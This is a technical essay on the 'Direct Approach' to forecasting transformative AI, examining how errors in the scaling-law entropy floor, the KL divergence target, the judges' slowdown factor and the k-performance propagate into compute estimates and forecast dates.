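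Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, had already connected loss to detection with a test of fixed length. If the judge may mistake human text for model text at some fixed rate, the chance of mistaking n tokens of model text for human text shrinks roughly as e^(−n × KL), where KL is the model's loss minus the entropy, so doubling the length roughly squares that chance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) likewise proves that the best possible detector can find any non-zero difference, given enough text. No finite model is therefore indistinguishable at every length, and a loss target has to be set for a specific length.

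### Judges who are slower than ideal

Real judges don't know p or q. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's log-odds move in the right direction but too slowly, by a constant slowdown factor S. The formula becomes

k ≈ 1.76 × S ÷ KL divergence

The target loss is the entropy floor plus the KL divergence at which a judge needs k tokens to recognise the model's text. If k is 10,000 and the judge has a slowdown of 50, meaning they need 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, the divergence must be 1.76 × 50 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0088 nats per token. Chinchilla's reducible loss in the replicated equation is 0.16, which is 18 times that divergence. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's text, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 560.

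Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence but weighs that fraction correctly. They treat this judge as equivalent to the slow judge, with a slowdown of 50 corresponding to noticing a fiftieth of the evidence. The average evidence per token is the same for both, but the stopping times differ slightly. The formula fits the inattentive judge, but a slow judge who feels 90% sure has actually seen enough evidence for near certainty and needs 2.20 × S ÷ KL tokens, 25% more than the formula gives.

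Sempere (2023) objects, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, that judges who are merely slow could notice this, estimate their slowdown and correct for it. After some feedback, they would see that their 90% judgements are almost always right and start answering sooner. Inattentive judges can't fix the problem this way, because they can't recover the evidence they missed.

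Sempere suspects that people also misread evidence, taking some signs of a model as signs of a person. If each token carries little evidence, a judge who reads 40% of the evidence backwards would be right only about 61% of the time when feeling 90% sure. To be right 90% of the time, this judge would need about 25 times as much text as an ideal judge. The 20-point margin between correctly read and misread evidence might suggest a slowdown of only 5, but the misread evidence also adds noise. A slowdown factor can still describe such a judge if the error rate is constant, but modest error rates can produce large factors.

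### The inputs and the resulting compute

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown or of the k-performance that would make a model transformative, so they averaged estimates from their colleagues at Epoch, using an arithmetic or geometric mean depending on which seemed more appropriate. The slowdown was 9.85 at the 15th percentile and 289 at the 85th, and the k-performance was 3,129 and 141,714 tokens at the same percentiles. They gave both inputs lognormal distributions, with medians of about 53 for the slowdown and 21,000 tokens for the k-performance.

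Epoch AI later explained that it based its estimate of k on the length of a scientific paper, because writing papers indistinguishable from real ones seemed a strong candidate for a transformative task. An average paper has 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens, so the median k is the length of nearly four papers.

These inputs give very different targets for the KL divergence, in nats per token:

| Slowdown | k = 3,129 | k = 21,000 | k = 141,714 |
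|---|---|---|---|
| 9.85 | 0.0055 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| 53 | 0.030 | 0.0044 | 0.0007 |
| 289 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.0036 |

The most lenient target, 0.16, is about what Chinchilla had already reached in 2022. The strictest is more than a thousand times lower.

The median inputs correspond to about 10³⁵ FLOP with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. If the two inputs are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from roughly 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP. This range doesn't include error in the scaling law. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett gave a narrower personal estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of about 10⁴⁰.

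The distribution also gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, and a reader of the forum post noticed that this implied about a 12% chance that transformative AI had already arrived. Barnett replied that this wasn't so bad for estimates made without looking at the present. In their report, Barnett and Besiroglu adjust for the fact that training runs of up to about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, which also lowers the probability of amounts slightly above that.

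Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound. It is an upper bound because imitating people is sufficient to match their performance but not necessary. A Go program, for example, can play far better than people and still be easy to tell apart from a human player. Developers may also find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement if models like today's remained the dominant approach. The bound is soft because it depends on input values that are guesses.

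In July 2023, Epoch AI adjusted its interactive forecast to bring the bound closer to a central estimate. It shrank the distance between each compute requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP to five-sevenths of its original size, measured in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. The fraction is another judgement, and it makes the forecast earlier. The last published version, from 2024, gave a median year of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084.

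### Whether indistinguishability implies competence

The central premise is that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model has no defect in competence, because a judge could use any defect to identify it. This argument is convincing for an ideal judge with unlimited text, but weaker once the target allows for a slower judge.

At a slowdown of 50, the model's total KL divergence over 10,000 tokens can be as high as 88 nats, while an ideal judge would need only 1.76 to be 90% sure that the model wrote the text. Suppose a paper has some crucial steps that an expert would almost certainly get right, but the model has only a one in a thousand chance of getting right. Each such step adds 6.9 nats to the divergence. The model could fail at a dozen of them in every paper and still meet the loss target, if it matched human text everywhere else. An expert reader would probably notice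 these errors, which would mean that the slowdown for them is far below 50. The target therefore guarantees competence only if its slowdown is right for the errors that matter.

A paper is also only the end product of research. Barnett argued that a model that consistently writes good, non-fraudulent papers presumably performs all the essential steps of research. But a judge who sees only the text can't check whether anyone ran the experiment, and invented results may look the same as real ones. One commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* said that science requires looking at the world. Barnett agreed and narrowed the claim to predicting when models can reason reliably over long sequences at a human level. Barnett also questioned the further assumption that such reasoning would lead to transformative AI.

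Another commenter objected that important new papers aren't samples from the distribution of existing ones, so the method may measure only how well a model restates what people already know. Barnett replied that he aimed to measure how hard it is to train a model to think over long sequences, and that GPT-3.5 already wrote original poetry. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a mathematical argument with an intuition. The KL divergence measures how closely a model matches a distribution, and the formula for k has no term for originality.

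Another objection in the same thread was that the length of the finished paper may be the wrong choice for k. An equation that describes nature may be very short, although finding it takes a long chain of thought. The available scaling law also describes general text, so a model could lower its average loss by learning about something other than science. Barnett accepted that the method needs a scaling law for scientific text, which he didn't have.

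Even very capable models have a recognisable style, and the method doesn't assume otherwise. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on 36,427 documents averaging about 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A forecaster who waited for models to become indistinguishable from human writers would recognise their abilities far too late, which is the main reason to treat the Direct Approach as an upper bound.

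### Reading the model's own text

The judge in the Direct Approach reads text that the model wrote, so the average evidence per token is Σ q log (q/p), or KL(q‖p), where q is the model's distribution and p is the distribution of human text. Training loss measures how well the model predicts human text, so the scaling law gives only KL(p‖q). Barnett and Besiroglu derive a formula for each direction, but their compute estimates rely on KL(p‖q).

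The two divergences are nearly equal if the model is slightly wrong everywhere. For example, if human text has two equally likely continuations and the model gives them 55% and 45%, both are about 0.005 nats. The divergences differ greatly if the model sometimes writes things that people never would.

Suppose a model is perfect except that 1% of the tokens it generates are impossible in human text. Its loss is only 0.01 nats above the floor, because it gives each real token 1% too little probability. The reverse KL divergence is infinite, because a single impossible token proves that a model wrote the text.

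| Calculation for an ideal judge | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Formula with KL(p‖q), from the loss | 175 |
| Formula with KL(q‖p) | 0 |
| True average, model's text | 89 |
| True average, human text | 219 |

Neither formula is right, because an impossible token takes the judge far past the stopping threshold. Sempere raised this problem, citing misshapen hands in AI-generated pictures as a rare but obvious tell. Here the loss-based formula is off by only about a factor of two for an ideal judge. The fixed-length test of Varshney and colleagues gives the exact answer, since the chance that n tokens contain no tell is 0.99ⁿ, which equals e^(−n × KL(p‖q)). So loss contains information about how easily a judge can spot the model's text, and the direction of the divergence does not by itself rule out using loss to estimate this.

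A bigger problem is that a single slowdown factor can't describe human judges, because they notice some differences from human text more easily than others. At the target of 0.0088 nats, one in every 114 tokens from a model could be something no person would write. Readers who recognised them would need about a hundred tokens, instead of 10,000, to identify the model. The same loss could also come from a slight preference for common words, which people might never notice.

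The context also differs. During training, a model predicts each token after human text, but when writing, it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites a theoretical result that, for a model with a KL divergence of ε, the entropy of its text at step t can differ from its loss by up to ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.0088, this limit is about 3 nats at the thousandth token, which is more than the total loss of a good model. This is a worst case, but it means that a low loss doesn't guarantee that long texts stay coherent.

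For prose, the same paper estimates that reducing the mismatch tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data at a typical scaling exponent of −0.10. The mismatch shrinks faster for code, with exponents of roughly −0.2 to −0.35. If long text drifts away from human writing, k-performance grows more slowly than the formula predicts, and the estimated compute is no longer a safe upper bound.

Developers have ways to prevent the drift, but these also break the link with loss. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, reduces the entropy of the output and raises the loss on human text. So does instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Another common method excludes unlikely tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that typical settings exclude 8% to 18% of the tokens that human writers chose.

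Even a model exactly at the entropy floor would then be easy to identify, though its text might read well. If the sampling settings excluded 8% of human tokens, an ideal judge who knew the settings would see an excluded token after about 13 tokens of human text, and would need at most about 27 tokens to recognise the model's. *The Truncation Blind Spot* also reports that low detectability is a poor guide to perceived quality, which is another reason to be careful about inferring competence from detectability.

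### Text that is not uniform

The derivation also assumes that language is stationary, meaning its statistics don't depend on the position in the text, and ergodic, meaning one sufficiently long text shows the same averages as the whole source. Under these assumptions, the evidence in a long text grows at a steady rate, even though each token depends on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that natural language has neither property, but think the approximation may still be useful.

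An average loss can hide large differences between texts. Suppose a model has a KL divergence of 0.0176 on half of all papers and zero on the other half. Its average is 0.0088, so it meets the target. With a slowdown of 50, judges would need about 5,000 tokens, half the intended length, to recognise the model on the first group of papers, and could never recognise it on the second. If the first group contains all the difficult research, the average is misleading.

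Sempere was unsure whether the assumption could hold for papers containing new discoveries, and asked whether the averages should cover every text that could be written or every text that ever will be. Either way, a model's training data contains no future or hypothetical texts. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* argued that texts also depend on events in the world that the model never sees, so assuming stationarity ignores much of the difficulty of becoming indistinguishable and makes the forecast too early. The commenter expected faster progress in code and mathematics, where a model can easily act and see the result. Sempere still considered the assumptions reasonable overall, as long as the forecast states them as conditions.

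### Evidence on the slowdown factor

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of the slowdown factor. Epoch AI called the factor perhaps the forecast's most subjective parameter and said reliable data didn't yet exist. The changelog for its interactive model, which runs to March 2024, lists no measurement either.

As a rough guide, Barnett suggested that a reader who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not of a short blog post, should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. One commenter made a similar estimate for ChatGPT and settled on 25 to 75. Both estimates rely on impressions of quality, and neither involves anyone trying to identify a text's author.

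Detection experiments show mainly how much the answer depends on the judge:

- In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged fragments of news, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between human and machine text.
- *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.
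- Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, detectors, hired people who often write with language models. The majority vote of five of them was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles.

A judge who can't detect any difference has an infinite slowdown, and by that standard any model would be human-level. Barnett and Besiroglu avoid this by specifying that the judge is a trained expert, who may also have unlimited time and tools. But if the tools include a detector as good as Gemini 4 Carbon, the slowdown may be much smaller than their median of 53, which would make the loss target stricter.

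Dividing these results by a machine's performance doesn't give a usable factor. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) found that extra text helped its detectors little beyond 75 to 100 tokens. But those detectors weren't ideal judges, and their texts and the models that generated them differed from those in the human studies. The human studies also used fixed-length texts, so they don't show when each reader became confident.

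Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers reveal a text one word at a time by pressing a key, and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They earn more for answering quickly and for being right about 90% of the time, and they practise until they are experienced. The slowdown is the average number of tokens they need divided by the number the ideal judge needs. Repeating the experiment with several models would test whether the slowdown is constant across them.

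The number of tokens the ideal judge needs depends on the KL divergence, and therefore on the entropy floor. If people needed 200 tokens to recognise Chinchilla, the slowdown would be 26 with the original equation's floor and 18 with the replication's. Researchers could avoid this problem by having people distinguish the outputs of two language models. Both models' probabilities are known, so the ideal judge's performance can be calculated without estimating a floor. However, the slowdown for telling two models apart may differ from the slowdown for telling a model from people.

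A forecaster who trusts the assumption of a constant slowdown could also skip the factor. If judges need 200 tokens today and the target is 10,000, the reducible loss has to fall 50-fold, whatever the slowdown is. The forecaster would still need the floor to work out how much compute that would take.

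## How an error in the floor changes the compute estimate

A forecaster turns a loss target into a compute estimate by solving the scaling law for C, the training compute. The estimate depends on the gap between the target and the floor, and that gap is often no larger than the error in the floor.

### From a loss target to compute

The same compute can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. Training is compute-optimal when the mix of N parameters and D tokens gives the lowest loss for C = 6ND. At that point, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens no longer helps, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Hoffmann and colleagues solved this for N and D:

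N = G(C/6)^a and D = (C/6)^b / G

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). Barnett and Besiroglu print G without its exponent. Using it that way would add about 14% to the compute from the replicated Chinchilla equation.

Putting N and D back into the scaling law makes both penalties shrink at the same rate:

L − E = K(C/6)^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β) and K = A/G^α + B × G^β

For a target loss L*, the required compute is therefore

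C = 6 × (K/(L* − E))^(1/γ)

The original equation has γ = 0.155 and K = 814, and the replication in *Chinchilla Scaling* has γ = 0.178 and K = 1,968. Halving the gap to the floor multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/γ), which is about 88 for the original equation and 49 for the replication.

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the effect of a small error in E when the other constants stay the same:

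d ln C / dE = 1/(γ(L* − E))

The denominator, γ(L* − E), is the rate at which the loss falls with the logarithm of compute at the target. The curve is almost flat near the floor, so a small increase in E greatly increases the compute needed to reach a target there. In the replicated equation, raising E by 0.01 nats multiplies the required compute by 1.4 for a target of 2.0 nats per token, by 2.1 for 1.9, and by 7.7 for 1.85.

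Raising the floor also changes the estimate far more than lowering it by the same amount. For a target loss of 1.85, lowering the replication's E by its standard error of 0.03 divides the estimated compute by 38, while raising it by 0.03 multiplies the estimate by almost a million. Raising it by 0.06 puts the floor above the target, so no amount of compute would reach the target.

### One loss target, two equations

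This table gives the compute-optimal training requirement for several targets, in nats per token:

| Target loss | Original equation (FLOP) | Replication (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 |
| 2.20 | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 |
| 2.00 | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3.2 |
| 1.90 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| 1.85 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 630 |
| 1.82 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10³³ | 160 million |
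| 1.80 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Unreachable | – |

The two equations agree at a loss of 2.5, which is well inside the range of the fitted runs. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the original equation, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about ten times that compute, for a model with 117 billion parameters trained on 8.5 trillion tokens. The replication puts the requirement at about 6,400 times Chinchilla's compute, for a model with 6.5 trillion parameters trained on 96 trillion tokens.

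The replication's compute estimate for a loss of 1.82 nats is meaningless as a forecast, because that loss is only 0.0028 nats above the estimated floor, E, and this gap is less than a tenth of E's standard error. A finite answer from the formula therefore isn't evidence that a target is reachable.

### A target stated as KL divergence

The Direct Approach sets its target as a distance above the floor, such as 0.0088 nats per token for a judge with a slowdown of 50 who needs 10,000 tokens. L* − E is then 0.0088, so E does not appear in the formula. An error in E still affects the estimate through K and γ, which come from the same fit and change with E.

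| Fit | E | γ | Compute for a loss of 1.85 | Compute for a KL divergence of 0.0088 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.693 | 0.155 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10³² |
| Replication | 1.817 | 0.178 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| Replication with the five excluded runs | 1.89 | 0.196 | Unreachable | 4 × 10²⁹ |

A higher floor increases the compute needed to reach a fixed loss but reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed KL divergence, by a factor of about 117 between the first two rows.

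At 10²⁰ FLOP, the first two equations both predict a loss of 2.55. The replication attributes more of that loss to the floor, which leaves a gap of 0.74 nats, compared with 0.86 in the original. Its γ is also larger, so its gap shrinks faster as compute grows. By 10²⁴ FLOP, the gap is 0.14 nats in the replication and 0.21 in the original, although the replication predicts a higher total loss.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* shows the same reversal in the full forecast. The organisation ran Epoch AI's Python notebook for the Direct Approach with both sets of constants. Switching to the replication's constants lowered the median compute for transformative AI from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, to the nearest order of magnitude, and moved the median year from 2054 to 2044. Including the five excluded runs made the forecast even earlier. These dates differ from those in Epoch AI's interactive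 model, probably because the notebook uses different inputs, so the shift is more informative than the dates.

For a target stated as KL divergence, the main danger is an error in the exponent γ. Zhao and Ren point out that the effect of uncertainty in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the forecast's distance from the fitted runs. At 10²¹ FLOP, the replicated equation gives a reducible loss of 0.49 nats, 55 times the target of 0.0088. If γ is 10% lower and the curve still passes through that point, reaching the target takes 12 times as much compute.

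### Why changing only E misstates the error

Changing only the floor in the equation can greatly overstate the error in a compute forecast or miss it. Putting the replication's floor into the original equation raises the compute for a loss of 1.85 from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a factor of 24,000, while the replication's full equation raises it by a factor of only 630. For the KL target, the same substitution leaves the compute unchanged, although the replication's full equation gives an estimate 117 times lower.

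Raising the floor E without changing the other parameters gives a wrong compute estimate because the altered equation no longer fits the data. An increase of 0.124 nats raises every predicted loss by the same amount, including the losses of runs that researchers have already measured. This shift is about six times the typical error of a good fit. A fit with a higher floor that still matches the data also has a larger exponent, which offsets part of the floor's effect on the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

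Sampling each constant independently from its published error bar has the same fault. The replication's β has a standard error of 0.02. Raising β by that amount without adjusting B lowers the predicted loss at 100 billion tokens by 0.08 nats, which is too large a change to fit the data.

Taking the floor from one fit and the curve from another causes a worse error. Adding the KL target of 0.0088 to the replication's floor gives a loss of 1.826. A forecaster who reads that loss off the original curve gets 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but either equation used with its own floor gives a requirement above 10³⁰ FLOP. A forecaster who wants to use a floor estimated elsewhere should fix E at that value and refit the other parameters so that the curve is consistent with it, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do across their range of floors.

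### Refitting all the constants together

A sounder procedure keeps each set of constants together:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training runs and refit all five constants.
2. If the new E is at or above the target loss, record the target as unreachable. Otherwise calculate γ, K and C from that refit. A KL target skips the check, because it is always above the floor.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
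4. Report the median and range of C, and the share of refits in which the target is unreachable.

In their replication, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation to 4,000 bootstrap samples of 240 runs each, mainly to see how the errors in the five constants vary together. Each refit also gives a value of C for any target, so most of the work needed to see how these errors affect C is already done. They started each search from one point instead of the usual grid because they had found that BFGS, a related optimiser, came very close to the minimum without the grid.

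Refits in which the target is unreachable should be counted as needing infinite compute. Leaving them out would remove the most pessimistic fits and make the target look easier to reach. Averaging C across refits is also useless, because a few refits with a floor just below the target would dominate the average.

The published standard errors give a rough estimate of the share of refitted floors that would make a target loss unreachable. If the refitted floors follow a normal distribution around 1.817, about 14% of them are above 1.85, so the median compute for a target of 1.85 is finite but the 90th percentile is infinite. For a target of 1.80, about 72% of the floors are too high, so "unreachable" in the earlier table should be read as "probably unreachable". Including the five excluded runs, out of 245, raises the share for 1.85 from 14% to about 82%, which shows the uncertainty better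 than either percentage alone.

A faster alternative uses the slopes of the fitted equation. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) takes this approach for predictions of how well image-and-text models perform. If J lists how much a prediction changes with each constant, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the constants, the variance of the prediction is

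σ² = JᵀΣJ

The matrix includes the correlations between constants, so this method avoids the mistake of changing them one at a time. It should work well for ln C when the target is far above every plausible floor. It fails close to the floor because it assumes that raising and lowering E by the same amount have equal and opposite effects, and because it cannot represent an unreachable target.

A forecaster can compare fits that match the actual runs about equally well by using Mlodozeniec and Frei's search, which produced the 74.6-fold disagreement on artificial data. The most optimistic estimate is the compute at which the lower edge of the prediction envelope reaches the target, and the most pessimistic is the compute at which the upper edge does. If the upper edge never reaches the target, then the target is unreachable under some near-optimal fits. Certifying one edge at one scale took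 them under a minute for a law with three constants, so the search is quick for a one-variable law.

Neither method can reveal a mistake in the equation itself. The calculation should therefore be repeated with another plausible equation, such as the coupled one with the extra exponent k. If training remains compute-optimal, reducible loss under the coupled equation falls as C^(−kγ), so kγ replaces γ and K^k replaces K in the formula for C.

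*Practical Scaling Laws* also points out that bootstrap refits show the uncertainty in the fitted curve but not how far a new run may land from it. The paper addresses this with conformal prediction, in which the researcher fits a curve to the smaller runs, tests it on the larger ones and uses the sizes of the errors to set the interval for a new prediction. The test runs must extend in the same direction as the forecast, for example towards larger models. This works for a run somewhat beyond the data, but no test runs exist anywhere near 10³⁰ FLOP.

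### Calculations that tolerate a poor floor

Forecasting the loss at a given compute is much more reliable than forecasting the compute needed to reach a given loss. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the original and replicated equations predict losses only 0.06 nats apart, even though their floors differ by 0.124 nats.

A precise loss forecast gives a fairly precise compute estimate where the curve is steep, but not necessarily near the floor. An error of 0.2%, the margin of Marin's forecast for the largest Delphi run, is 0.004 nats on the replicated curve at 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to about 17% of the compute. Nearer the floor, where the reducible loss is 0.0088 nats, the same percentage error changes the compute estimate by a factor of 7 in one direction and 20 in the other.

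The formulas for the best split between parameters and tokens also omit E, but they do depend on the exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can leave out the floor altogether. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, asked how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on two Wikipedia datasets and the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text. Their equation adds the effect of time to the usual scaling law:

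L = E + (A/N^α)e^(−pt) + (B/D^β)e^(−qt)

Here t is the year of publication, counted from a reference year, and p and q are the rates at which better algorithms shrink the two penalties. This progress doubles effective data every (β/q) × ln 2 years and effective parameters every (α/p) × ln 2 years. The two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

These doubling times depend only on ratios of exponents. Setting E to zero lowers α, β, p and q, but if it lowers them all by about the same proportion, the ratios barely change.

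Ho and colleagues generally left out the floor, E, because they couldn't estimate it well from their data. Their preferred model gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Adding a separate floor for each dataset changed the estimate to 8.8 months (4.2 to 18.7). They conclude that leaving out E doesn't affect their result.

That check is weaker than it looks because the second model was almost the same as the first. Its fitted floor was practically zero for the larger Wikipedia dataset, with an interval reaching only 0.25 nats, and slightly negative for the smaller one. The check therefore doesn't show how a realistic floor would affect the result. The cancellation in the ratios is the better reason to trust the result, but it doesn't extend to the other constants, and Ho and colleagues warn against relying on those to decide how to scale a model.

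### The floor's error beside the others

In the Direct Approach, k and the slowdown can introduce much larger errors than the floor. The KL target is proportional to the slowdown divided by k, so compute is proportional to (k ÷ slowdown)^(1/γ). The relationship between compute and k-performance, which Barnett and Besiroglu describe as linear, is linear only on logarithmic axes. Under the replicated equation, a tenfold increase in k requires about 400,000 times the compute, and a factor-of-two error in either k or the slowdown changes the compute estimate 49-fold.

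The next table converts the main uncertainties into orders of magnitude of compute, using the replicated equation for k and the slowdown:

| Source of error | Range | Effect on compute, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| k-performance | 3,129 to 141,714 tokens (middle 70%) | 9.3 |
| Slowdown | 9.85 to 289 (middle 70%) | 8.2 |
| Ten years of algorithmic progress | Doubling every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval) | 5.5 |
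| Scaling fit, KL target of 0.0088 | Original or replication | 2.1 |
| Scaling fit, loss target of 1.85 | Original or replication | 2.8, or unlimited if the floor is above 1.85 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because they mix two kinds of interval with differences between two fits, but the ranking for the KL target is clear. If k and the slowdown are independent, their combined range is about 12.4 orders of magnitude. Adding the scaling fit's 2.1 orders of magnitude as another independent error would widen this only to 12.6. Barnett and Besiroglu suspected in 2023 that k might be a larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law.

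The scaling fit also determines how much the other errors matter, because 1/γ multiplies them. With the original constants, the same ranges for k and the slowdown spread the compute estimate over 14.3 orders of magnitude instead of 12.4.

Unlike the other errors, the error from algorithmic progress grows with the length of the forecast. If required compute halves every 8.4 months, it falls by 4.3 orders of magnitude in ten years. At the ends of the interval for the halving time, it falls by 2.5 or 8.0 orders of magnitude. This assumes that past progress continues at a constant rate, which Ho and colleagues don't establish. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they found no improvement that large in their data.

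How many years an order of magnitude of compute represents depends on the forecast. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and larger training runs together increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold from 2014 to 2023, or slightly more than one order of magnitude per year. At that pace, the 117-fold disagreement over the KL target equals about two years of growth. In the notebook that Convergence Analysis used, a similar change moved the median by ten years, probably because the forecast assumes slower growth later.

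Convergence Analysis also varied the two judgement-based inputs in Epoch AI's interactive model, which then gave a median year of 2033 for the arrival of transformative AI. Raising the range for k tenfold moved the median to 2057. Assuming judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the model accounts for the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived.

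A forecaster with a fixed loss target doesn't use k or the slowdown in the calculation, so the scaling fit may well be the largest source of error, and better evidence about the floor is much more useful in this case.
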